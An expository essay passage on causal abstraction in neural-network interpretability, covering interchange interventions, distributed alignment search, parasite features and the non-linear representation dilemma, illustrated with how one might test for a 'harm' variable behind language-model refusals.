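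### Borrowing a value from another input

Setting h1 and h2 to 0 gave them the values they have on the input (1, 1, 1, 1). This is an interchange intervention, in which researchers run the network on one input, the base, but give some of its variables the values they take on another input, the source. They do the same in the simple model and compare the outputs.

For refusals, the base might be a request for a bath bomb recipe and the source a request for instructions to build a pipe bomb. If we have found the network's variable for harm, setting that variable to its value from the pipe bomb request should make the network refuse the bath bomb request.

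Borrowing a value from another input has an advantage over adding an arbitrary amount of a direction, because the network actually computes the borrowed value. It can still produce unusual states. In the matching network, any value for the first pair can occur with any value for the second, but in a language model, combining the harm value from one request with everything else from another might create a state that no request would produce.

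Interchange interventions can distinguish networks that perform equally well on ordinary inputs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines networks trained on images of digits, where a pointer determines which digit matters. Accuracy on images like those the networks had already seen could not show which features they were using. For one set of networks, the intended simple model mispredicted the results of 52% of the interventions that changed at most two variables.

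Even toy examples can require a lot of tests. In the larger matching network, each of the four objects is a circle, square or triangle, so there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. An intervention on both B1 and B2 needs a base and two sources, which makes 81³ = 531,441 combinations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that confirms the simple model for this network. Nobody can try every combination of requests to a language model, so researchers have to test a sample.

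### Why trained networks need a translation

Someone designed the matching network by hand so that each coarse variable would have its own neurons. A trained network usually spreads each variable over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to several variables.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what this does to causal abstraction with a network that has only two hidden units. Its task is to say whether both of its inputs are 1. Rounding the weights to two decimal places, the units are

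h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2 and h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2,

and the network answers "yes" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. This works for all four inputs. On (1, 1), for instance, the units are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88.

The natural simple model has one variable for each input and outputs "yes" if both are 1. Suppose we match h1 with the first variable and h2 with the second. We use (0, 1) as the base and take the first variable's value from (1, 1). In the simple model, both variables are then 1, so the output should be "yes". But in the network, h1 becomes 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94. The sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs "no".

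It would be a mistake to conclude that the network has no variable for its first input. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, and each hidden unit therefore contains a mixture of the two. If we rotate the activations back, we get new variables

z1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2 and z2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2,

which are equal to x1 and x2. Borrowing z1 from (1, 1) now gives z1 = 1 and z2 = 1. Rotating these values forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28 for the hidden units, and the network answers "yes", as the simple model predicts.

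Such a rotation is a translation, a reversible change of the variables we use to describe the network. A simple model is an abstraction-under-translation if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose abstraction-under-translation as an account of what it means for a system to implement an algorithm.

The definition depends on which translations we permit. In one example, a circuit that solves the matching task has two intermediate variables. D1 represents whether the two inputs in the first pair are the same, but the circuit doesn't use it. D2 represents whether the pairs match, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs and copies to the output.

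The simple model with B1 and B2 is an abstraction-under-translation of this circuit. B1 is D1, and we can define B2 from D1 and D2 because the second pair is the same exactly when D1 and D2 have the same value. This translation is reversible. But the corresponding interventions are peculiar, because setting B1 to "different" requires us to fix D1 and also rewrite the rule for D2 so that it gives whether the second pair differs. Most people would hesitate to say that this circuit compares each pair and then compares the results. Allowing every reversible translation would make the definition far too easy to meet, so researchers usually allow only rotations or other linear translations.

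Such restrictions fit how studies of refusal use directions, where the amount along a direction is one coordinate of a rotated activation space. However, researchers have found small networks with variables that cannot be found with any linear translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case in a pretrained large language model, although some features of these models need several dimensions.

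### Searching for the right rotation

A layer of a large network has far too many possible rotations to try by hand. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds one by trial and gradual improvement. It works as follows:

1. Researchers write down a simple model and choose a layer of the network.
2. They start with some rotation of that layer's activations and assign a few of the rotated coordinates to each coarse variable.
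3. They run the network on a base and a source, rotate both sets of activations, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back.
4. They let the network finish and compare its output with what the simple model predicts.
5. They adjust the rotation slightly to bring the two closer together, and repeat this with many other pairs of inputs.

The network's weights stay fixed, and only the rotation changes. The coordinates that remain after step 2 hold whatever the simple model leaves out. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a subspace for activity irrelevant to the behaviour.

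Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a network that had learned the matching task from examples and solved it perfectly. They found a rotation under which every interchange intervention had the effect the simple model predicted. So under every intervention they tested, the network behaves as though it checks each pair and then compares the results. Groups of unrotated neurons did not give a constructive abstraction of this network, so a researcher who looked only at neurons would have missed the structure.

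The first version of the method required researchers to decide in advance how many coordinates each variable should have. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) lets the search adjust this number, and applies the method to Alpaca, a language model, as it judges whether a price lies between two amounts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits this work with making interchange interventions practical beyond small, controlled settings. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used a similar search to argue that a Llama model relies on ordinary base-10 addition when it reasons about things that come in cycles.

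Most refusal directions in earlier studies came from subtracting one average from another, which requires no hypothesis about what the variable does. Distributed alignment search instead selects directions by their effects under intervention. It is therefore less likely to return a direction that merely correlates with harm, but it can also create the effect researchers are looking for.

### What a score below 100% means

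A simple model will rarely match a large network's output under every interchange intervention. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of these interventions for which the two outputs match. A simple model with high accuracy is an approximate abstraction of the network.

The score depends on which interventions researchers try. The matching network with the wrong sign, +0.99, in the last two weights disagrees with the simple model only when both pairs differ. If half of all pairs differ, both differ in a quarter of cases and the accuracy is 75%. If only one pair in ten differs, both differ in one case in a hundred and the accuracy is 99%, though the network hasn't changed. Ana and Ben got different refusal rates from the same model for the same reason.

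The 75% average also doesn't show where the simple model fails. The model is completely right in three cases and completely wrong in the fourth. The best response would be to keep B1 and B2 but change the final rule to "both are the same". The revised model would score 100%, because the network with the wrong sign reports a match only if both pairs are the same.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding such patterns. The method sorts inputs by how well interchange interventions between them agree with the simple model. This separates the inputs where the interpretation works from those where it doesn't, and researchers can then ask what distinguishes the two groups. For refusals, the method might show that a harm variable works for requests in English but not in Hindi, which would be much more useful to know than an overall score of 80%.

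Another option is to report the worst disagreement instead of the average, as Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) do in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. By this standard, the network with the wrong sign fails badly no matter how rarely both pairs differ. The choice resembles the one between saying that a model refuses over 90% of harmful requests and saying that it refuses all of them.

A high score can also be weaker evidence than it looks. If a network refuses 95% of the time under the interventions in a test, a causal model that always predicts refusal will score 95% without containing any variable for harm. Researchers need to compare a score with that of such a trivial model.

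Sometimes a simple model with exceptions explains more than an exactly true one. Suppose a network solves the matching task except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. We could add the exception to B1's definition and get a perfect score, or we could keep the original B1 and say that the network misrepresents that pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the second description may be better, for example if further training would tend to correct the error. Likewise, if a request for a bath bomb recipe activates a network's harm variable, we would naturally call this a mistake rather than redefine the variable as "harmful, or about bath bombs".

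### What a perfect score leaves open

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for all variables means every possible intervention has the same effect in the simple model and the network. In practice, a perfect score covers only the interventions researchers have tried. Even if they could try them all, the coarse variable might not represent what its name suggests.

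Geiger, Wu and colleagues found an example of this themselves. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. Their simple model had a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal", and their search found a rotation that matched it 100% of the time.

On closer inspection, the variable had two parts, one for the identity of each word. Copying both words from another input also copies the relation between them. So this part of the network had stored "dog" and "mammal" but had not yet computed that one implies the other. In the matching network, the variable for whether two objects are the same did not split into variables for the objects. Both simple models scored 100%, but the network had already computed the relation only in the matching task.

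*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a more serious problem. A language model might correctly write "is" after "The key next to the counter" and "are" after "The keys next to the counter", with some direction in its activations controlling the choice. We could then add a neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on anything.

As an invented example, suppose the value along the controlling direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the new neuron's value is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman. "The man next to the counter" then gives (−1, −2), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (−1, 2). Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives a new variable equal to the sum of the two values divided by √2. Replacing the value of this variable in the man's sentence with its value in the woman's sentence changes the man's activations from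 (−1, −2) to (1, 0). The value along the controlling direction is now 1, so the model writes "are". This makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose the verb, although the gender neuron has no effect on that choice.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, which combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with another that steers the output. In two experiments, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, they found that distributed alignment search can produce such features when it is allowed to use linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching a simple model under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

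In the imagined case, ordinary use of the model would expose the error, because without any intervention the model still writes "is" after "the woman". A parasite feature for refusal could be harder to detect. Suppose a network refuses requests because they contain alarming words, but also has a direction that tracks harm without affecting the output. If every harmful request in a test contains alarming words and no harmless one does, the network refuses exactly the harmful requests. A search could then combine the inactive direction with the one that triggers refusals, and researchers could mistake the result for a harm variable that the network uses. They could guard against this by including harmful requests without alarming words, or harmless requests with them.

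### How this relates to Woodward's account

Causal abstraction and Woodward's conditional irrelevance address much the same problem. Both require that different fine-grained states with the same coarse-grained value have the same effect. In the matching network, "different" can take the form (1, 0) or (0, 1), but which form it takes makes no difference to the output once B1 and B2 are fixed. Both also allow exceptions outside a certain range. Woodward limits the values of the variables, while causal abstraction limits the interventions that have translations.

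Woodward's condition concerns a single explanandum, whereas a causal abstraction has to get every variable in the simple model right. If the simple model says that harm affects both whether a model refuses and how it answers a question about harm, intervening on the harm variable has to produce both effects. Zhao and colleagues came close to testing this when they asked models whether a request could cause harm. Their results gave only partial support, because steering along the refusal direction sometimes changed the answer too.

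The two accounts can also disagree about what we may leave out. Suppose the first pair differs and the second does not, and we set k1 to 0. The network then reports a match, although B1 and B2 have not changed. By Woodward's definition, k1 is relevant to the output even when we hold B1 and B2 fixed. But the simple model is still a constructive abstraction, because interventions on k1 do not translate into it. Causal abstraction lets us skip links in a causal chain, just as a driver can explain why a car sped up without mentioning the fuel line.

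Woodward demands more in another respect, because he requires that intervening on each coarse variable can change what is being explained. Causal abstraction allows a simple model to contain a variable on which nothing else depends, provided that the network has something corresponding to it. A simple model can therefore be true of a network even if some of its variables don't help to explain the output.

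Woodward's account also gives little guidance on finding variables outside the set we started with. Translation addresses this directly. Someone who considers only individual neurons might conclude that every detail of a layer matters, even though a rotation would reveal two variables that capture everything relevant.

### Whether a network has causes at all

Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that a machine learning system is a mathematical object, and so has no causes or effects. Nothing causes two and two to make four, for example. This would make talk of causes inside a network misplaced. A physical computer has causes and effects, but he thinks that a network, like a program, is not identical to any one computer. If a chip overheats and the computer prints a different answer, we say that the computer malfunctioned, not that the network gives that answer.

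Buijsman thinks explanations like Woodward's can still be useful here. An output still depends on the input, because a different input could have led to a different output. He removes the word "cause" from Woodward's four conditions on an intervention and finds that changes to a network can meet what remains. For example, a change to the input can affect the output only through the function that the network computes.

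The direction of explanation is harder to recover. A cause explains its effect and not the reverse, so we explain a model's refusal by the request it received. But mathematical dependence can run both ways. For example, programmers have tools that start from a desired output and calculate the smallest change to the input that would produce it.

Buijsman argues that a network, as a mathematical object, gets its causal direction from the physical processes that carry it out. The program specifies an order, so any computer that runs the network has to compute the early layers before the later ones. Overwriting an activation in an early layer can change later values, but overwriting the output does not change the input.

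This seems enough for explaining refusals. Someone who thinks only physical things have causes can take each causal claim to be about the computer running the network, while someone who agrees with Buijsman can take it to be about mathematical dependence. As long as the computer works properly, they will give the same answers about what would happen if a request or an activation were different. Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition fits either reading, because it relates one causal model to another. To apply it to a brain or a computer, we first have to describe the brain or computer as a causal model.

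### Choosing what to test

We can use causal abstraction to test whether a simple model is true of a network, but somebody has to propose the model first. Vilas and colleagues complain that researchers often choose their level of abstraction arbitrarily. They see some progress in methods that adjust the variables of a high-level theory to fit the data better, but think researchers need similar guidance in choosing parts inside the network.

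They recommend using each side of the match to constrain the other. Their example is speech recognition. Theorists had long supposed that listeners must divide a stream of sound into segments. Neuroscientists studying how the brain does this found it helpful to ignore the connections between individual neurons and study the rhythms of whole groups. They used the theory of the task to decide what to look for, and their knowledge of the brain limited which theories were plausible.

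Studies of refusal usually start from the categories in a developer's policy or a public dataset, which people wrote to decide what models should refuse, not to describe how networks work. A network might respond to how severe a harm is, or to whether the user seems to intend it. A yes-or-no variable for "harmful" could still score well if severity and intent usually occur together. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to specify a simple causal model for each and test them on requests where their predictions differ, such as a mild harm the user clearly intends and a severe one the user hasn't noticed.

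## Why a network may fit many high-level descriptions

Testing several simple causal models is worthwhile only if some of them can fail. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task if researchers may use any reversible translation of the network's activations. An algorithm here is a simple causal model that gives the right outputs, so no such model has to fail.

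If a network refused exactly the harmful requests, it would implement "work out whether the request is harmful, and refuse if it is", along with every other procedure that leads to the same refusals. A perfect score under interchange interventions would not be evidence for any of them.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has five assumptions:

- One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts, because one can list them in order of length.
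- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer would lead to that output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables can have a number of its own in a suitable layer, and every layer has at least one number to spare.
- The network solves the task.

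The second assumption is the least obvious. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, meet it with probability one when their weights are still random and the arithmetic is exact. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network of a simpler type and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail, since some language models can never rank certain tokens first, but this seems to be rare.

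None of the assumptions concerns how the network arrives at its outputs.

### A translation that works like a lookup table

We can see the idea of the proof with only four requests. Suppose a network refuses the first two and answers the others:

1. Build a pipe bomb
2. Forge a prescription
3. Build a birdhouse
4. Bake a loaf of bread

An implausible algorithm can also の match the network's replies. It has one variable, V, for whether the request is about building something. If V is correct, the algorithm refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and if V is incorrect, it does the opposite. V is always correct unless somebody intervenes on it, so the algorithm gives the same four replies as the network.

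To make the network implement this algorithm, we redescribe its activations with two new variables, each holding the request's number. The pipe bomb request becomes (1, 1), the prescription request becomes (2, 2), and so on. We read V from the first number, where 1 and 3 mean "building" and 2 and 4 mean "not building".

An interchange intervention on V replaces the first number with the one from another request. If we start from the pipe bomb request and copy from the prescription request, we get (2, 1). No request produces this state, so we can choose which activations it stands for. V is now wrong about the pipe bomb, so the algorithm answers, and we pick unused activations that make the network answer too. The table shows the reply we need for each combination.

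| Base request | V from 1 | V from 2 | V from 3 | V from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pipe bomb | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
| 2. Prescription | Answer | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| 3. Birdhouse | Answer | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| 4. Bread | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Answer |

In four of the sixteen cells, the request supplies its own value, so nothing changes. We chose the activations for the other twelve to fit the algorithm, so the algorithm scores 100% even though we never looked at how the network decides what to refuse.

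The full proof does this layer by layer for an unlimited number of inputs. There are more real numbers than texts, so a single activation with unlimited decimal places could identify any text. The translation also never runs out of unused activations. All activations close enough to ones that lead to a refusal also lead to a refusal, and there are more of these than the translation can use. The spare number in each layer records what came before, so later variables can depend on it.

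Strictly speaking, the theorem is about idealised networks, whose activations have unlimited precision. On a real computer, an activation stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, far too few to give every possible request its own number. This limit is only a little reassuring, because researchers usually assign many activations to each variable and test a limited set of requests.

The theorem also doesn't affect claims about behaviour, such as Ana and Ben's refusal rates. The algorithm has to give the same output as the network for every input, so if a model helps with bath bombs, no translation will make it implement an algorithm that refuses to help. The theorem casts doubt only on claims about which variables the network computes on the way to a refusal.

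### The candle and the traffic light

Philosophers had a similar worry about physical objects long before anyone applied it to language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem to Hilary Putnam's and John Searle's arguments against the idea that a system implements a computation whenever we can match its states with the computation's states. On that idea, almost anything seems to implement almost any computation. For example, a burning candle gets shorter every minute. If we match the first minute with red, the second with green, the third with amber and the fourth with red again, the candle goes through the states of a traffic light.

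The natural reply is that the candle doesn't match what the traffic light would have done in other circumstances. If an engineer forces the light to red, green still follows, but nothing we do to the candle corresponds to this. David Chalmers proposed that a system implements a computation only if it has separate parts that match the computation's parts and affect one another in the same way.

Causal abstraction includes requirements of this kind. The theorem shows that they aren't enough if we may choose any translation, though many philosophers expected them to be. Unlike the candle, the network with the absurd variable V gives the right result under every intervention in the table.

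Geiger, Harding and Icard think that someone who cares only about what-if questions and control has no reason to object. Anyone who had the translation could control the network's replies by setting V. But Woodward also requires that someone who has an explanation can work out its answers, and nobody can write down the proof's translation for a real language model. This gives him a reason to reject explanations that exist only in principle, but not translations that researchers can find.

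### Searching for the translations

Sutter and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for such translations. They compared searches that used only the neurons as they were, searches that could rotate the activations, and searches that could also bend the activation space with a reversible neural network.

The first experiment used the matching task and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, but with reversible networks it scored nearly 100% in all three. A researcher who had used only rotations might have concluded that the third layer no longer contains the results of the two checks.

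The score was also above 80% in a network with random weights, which had not learned the task or anything else.

The same thing happened in Pythia, a family of language models. The task uses text that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to, leaving the model to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, for whether the names come in the same order the second time. With random weights, the models scored 100% at every size tested, from 31 to 410 million weights. The two smallest models don't learn the task even after full training, but the search still found translations for their trained versions, with lower scores.

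The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail at the task. But when researchers test an algorithm by intervening, the translation determines which activations the later layers receive, so it can supply an answer that the network would never produce by itself.

One algorithm for the matching task, which stores the first object and does everything else in a single step, scored only about 50% even with a reversible network, no better than guessing. When the search had only 1,000 examples to fit, it exceeded 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never got past 55%. Apparently the translation could memorise the smaller set but not the larger one.

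The activations suggest why this algorithm was so hard to fit. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both checks (whether the first pair is the same, and whether the second is) lay about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs that didn't. The network had kept the results of the comparisons and nearly erased the identities of the objects, so a translation that recovers the first object has to magnify tiny differences. Although a translation always exists under the theorem's assumptions, we can learn something about the network from how hard it is to find.

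### Rival explanations without any translation

Forbidding translations would still leave more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports experiments on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and its task was to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

The experiments followed two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. In the first, researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its variables. The experiments tested only two algorithms on this network, and both matched it perfectly, each in several places. In the second strategy, researchers start with circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its outputs on their own, and then interpret each circuit's neurons as steps in an algorithm. Many circuits made no errors, and each of these had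 several interpretations that fitted its activations.

A hallway lamp with two switches shows how this can happen. The lamp is lit if exactly one switch is up. Suppose a network receives the switches as x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and computes

- r = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- s = max(0, x1 − r) and t = max(0, x2 − r)

It predicts that the lamp is lit if s + t is above 0.

Someone who studies r will find that it is 1 only if both switches are up. They can describe the network as an algorithm that checks whether both switches are up, then lights the lamp if at least one is up but not both. This description is exactly true of the network. If only the first switch is up and we set r to 1, the value it has when both are up, then s and t are both 0 and the lamp goes off, as the algorithm predicts. Someone who studies s and t instead will find that s is 1 only if the first switch alone is up, and t is 1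 only if the second alone is up. They can describe the network as an algorithm that checks for each of these two cases and lights the lamp if either is true, and this description also passes every test.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if they posit different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The two accounts of the lamp are incompatible by this definition, but we can accept both, because they seem to be parts of one longer account in which the network computes r and then uses it to compute s and t. Similarly, if one team finds a harm variable in layer 10 and another finds it in layer 14, the network may have carried it forward from the earlier layer to the later one.

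Rival explanations are a more serious problem when no single, longer account contains both. A count of perfect scores doesn't show how often that happens, so the finding that there are many explanations is less alarming than it sounds. But it does mean that researchers who find one algorithm with a perfect score should not assume it is the only one.

### Allowing only linear translations

Most researchers allow only linear translations, so the theorem doesn't apply to their work. The absurd algorithm about building would usually fail under this restriction, because a rotation can't give each combination of values any effect we like.

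Sutter and colleagues tested this in networks whose algorithm they already knew. The task was to decide whether "a and b, or b and c" is true, where a, b and c are each true if two particular objects are the same. One algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c", then checks whether either is true. Another computes "a or c", then checks whether it and b are both true, which always gives the same result.

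One network was trained to store the variables of the first algorithm in particular neurons, and another to store those of the second. With rotations, the right algorithm scored about 100% in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first and 65% in the second. With reversible networks in place of rotations, the difference almost disappeared.

This is good evidence that linear translations can identify the right algorithm. However, training had placed the variables in separate groups of neurons, where a linear search was bound to find them, so the result doesn't show that networks store variables linearly when they aren't trained to.

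Other evidence on that question is mixed. Researchers have found linear variables for sentiment, truthfulness, grammar and much else, but mostly with methods that could only find linear ones. Researchers also have a reason to expect them, since later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction. In the largest Pythia model tested, the score with rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own ability at the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear view, but they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. But the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even a rotation may add something the model lacks.

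Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of the activations encoded a symbol's identity, and their size encoded its position in the sequence. The same symbol at two positions therefore lay along one line, and no rotation could separate its identity from its position.

Some disagreements are about what "linear" means. Certain language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this as evidence against linear representation, but Geiger, Harding and Icard describe such cases as linear features with more than one dimension. Each view is partly right, because a rotation can separate the plane containing the circle from everything else, but no single direction in that plane gives the day. Researchers who look for one direction per variable, as in most studies of refusal,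 could miss a variable like this.

A compromise would be to allow any translation but prefer simple ones. As the largest Pythia model learned its task, simpler and simpler reversible networks were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the translation seems to reflect what the model has learned. But nobody knows how to weigh complexity against accuracy, for example whether to believe a rotation that gives 85% or a complicated translation that gives 99%. Researchers who trained classifiers to read variables from activations argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

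### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer not to restrict translations in the definition of implementation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm if any translation makes the two match, but add that many true claims of this kind explain very little. A good explanation should also help us predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training.

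One example is a child who can match pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If she does this by checking whether the two items in each pair are the same, she should also manage with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, we were wrong about how she did it, or at least about how general her method was.

Huang and colleagues (2025), whose work Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss, applied this idea to language models. A model that can judge whether a price lies between two amounts might be given the same question in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Using only linear translations, they located the algorithm's variables in the model and used them to predict its behaviour on such variants, including ones where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it had fitted the new input into the algorithm it already used.

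Sutter and colleagues ran a similar test in their Pythia experiments. In the main experiment, the sentences used for the search and the test contained the same names. When the two sets had different names, they could no longer find a translation that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, reversible networks still scored 100%, and rotations scored reasonably well. So the perfect score in the untrained model probably depended on the particular names, much as our lookup table depends on the numbers of the four requests.

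This is a success for the approach, but it has limits. The new names exposed the untrained network but did not show whether the rotation or the reversible network better describes the trained one. In the task with a, b and c, the wrong algorithm scored almost perfectly on inputs that were not used in the search, though they were of the same kind as those that were.

Anyone who offers an explanation should therefore say which inputs it covers. For example, the explanation "The model refuses because its harm variable is high" might predict replies to single questions but fail in long conversations.

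We should also ask whether the internal variable explains anything that a simpler description doesn't. If a simple rule about the wording of requests predicts refusals as well as a harm variable does, successful predictions give us little reason to believe the model has such a variable. Huang and colleagues' result is interesting because looking inside the model helped where other methods struggled.

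A network may also have no high-level explanation that predicts well. Someone could understand every step of its calculation and still find no short description of it in terms of harm, topic or wording, as with the hash function that scrambles a novel. The theorem guarantees only that we can translate the network into a simple algorithm, and the translation may contain all the detail that the algorithm leaves out.

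### What it takes to represent harm

One could instead admit only variables that represent something, and use an independent account of representation to decide which ones do. Harding (2023), as Geiger, Harding and Icard summarise her, gives three criteria for saying that part of a system represents a property in a task:

- **Information:** it carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
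- **Misrepresentation:** it can be wrong about the property.

In the matching task, the variable for whether the two objects in the second pair are the same meets all three criteria. It correlates with whether they are the same, the final answer depends on it, and if we set it to "different" when they are the same, both the variable and the answer are wrong.

The absurd variable V also seems to meet Harding's criteria. We can tell from its value whether the request is about building. Changing it changes the reply as the algorithm predicts, which is how researchers usually test for use. And we can make it wrong by copying in a value from another request. The criteria would exclude V only if "use" required more, for example that the network relies on the information when nobody intervenes. But then we need a way to find out what the network relies on, which was the original problem.

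### Misjudging harm or tracking something else

The criteria are more useful for clarifying what is in question when a model answers a harmful request. In Zhao and colleagues' study, many of the harmful requests that Qwen2 answered looked harmless in its activations. Perhaps the variable represented some category narrower than harm in general, and correctly placed these requests outside it. In that case, the activations would not show that the model had misclassified the requests.

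Suppose we test a model on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. It refuses 480 of the harmful ones and answers everything else. An internal variable is high when the model refuses and low when it answers. The 20 harmful requests it answers all ask what to feed an animal to make it ill. We could say that the variable represents harm and is correct for 98% of the requests, or that it represents harm other than feeding animals something bad and is correct for all of them.

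The second description fits better, but only because we wrote it after looking at the results. We could do the same for any variable in any network by listing the requests on which it is high and calling that list the category. The variable would then never misclassify a request. If we always chose the description with the best fit, misrepresentation would be impossible, and so, by Harding's third criterion, would representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that misrepresentation seems to require that we sometimes prefer a less accurate description.

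The 20 requests all involve both animals and food. Perhaps the variable tracks harm to people and ignores animals. Or perhaps it tracks harm of every kind, but stays low here because questions about food look so much like requests for recipes. Both descriptions fit the 1,000 requests equally well if none of the others harmed an animal or used food to do harm. Two new kinds of request can distinguish between them: requests to harm animals that don't involve food, and requests to harm people using food.

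| New request | If it tracks harm to people | If it tracks harm but food misleads it |
|---|---|---|
| Injure an animal without using food | Answers | Refuses |
| Make a person ill with food | Refuses | Answers |

Suppose the model refuses the first request and answers the second. This would show that the variable depends on food and not on animals, but someone could still insist that it correctly tracks "harmful and not about food". Whether the result counts as an error depends on what we think the variable is supposed to do.

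Geiger, Harding and Icard mention two considerations that could supply such a standard. One is simplicity. "Harm" is a simpler category than "harm that doesn't involve food", and simpler descriptions may predict better in the long run. The other is whether the system tends to correct the error, as with the network that misjudged one pair in the matching task.

The second consideration is harder to apply to a chat model than to a child. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't learn from having answered a harmful request. The developer corrects it instead, by a standard that would be the same whatever the variable represented. But the model's response to correction is still informative. Suppose the developer trains it on a few examples to refuse requests about poisoning dogs with food. If it then also refuses requests to poison a guest's dinner, this supports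 the view that it had a general variable for harm that gave wrong values when food was involved. If it learns to refuse only the requests about dogs, it is harder to see what we gain by saying that it represented harm all along.
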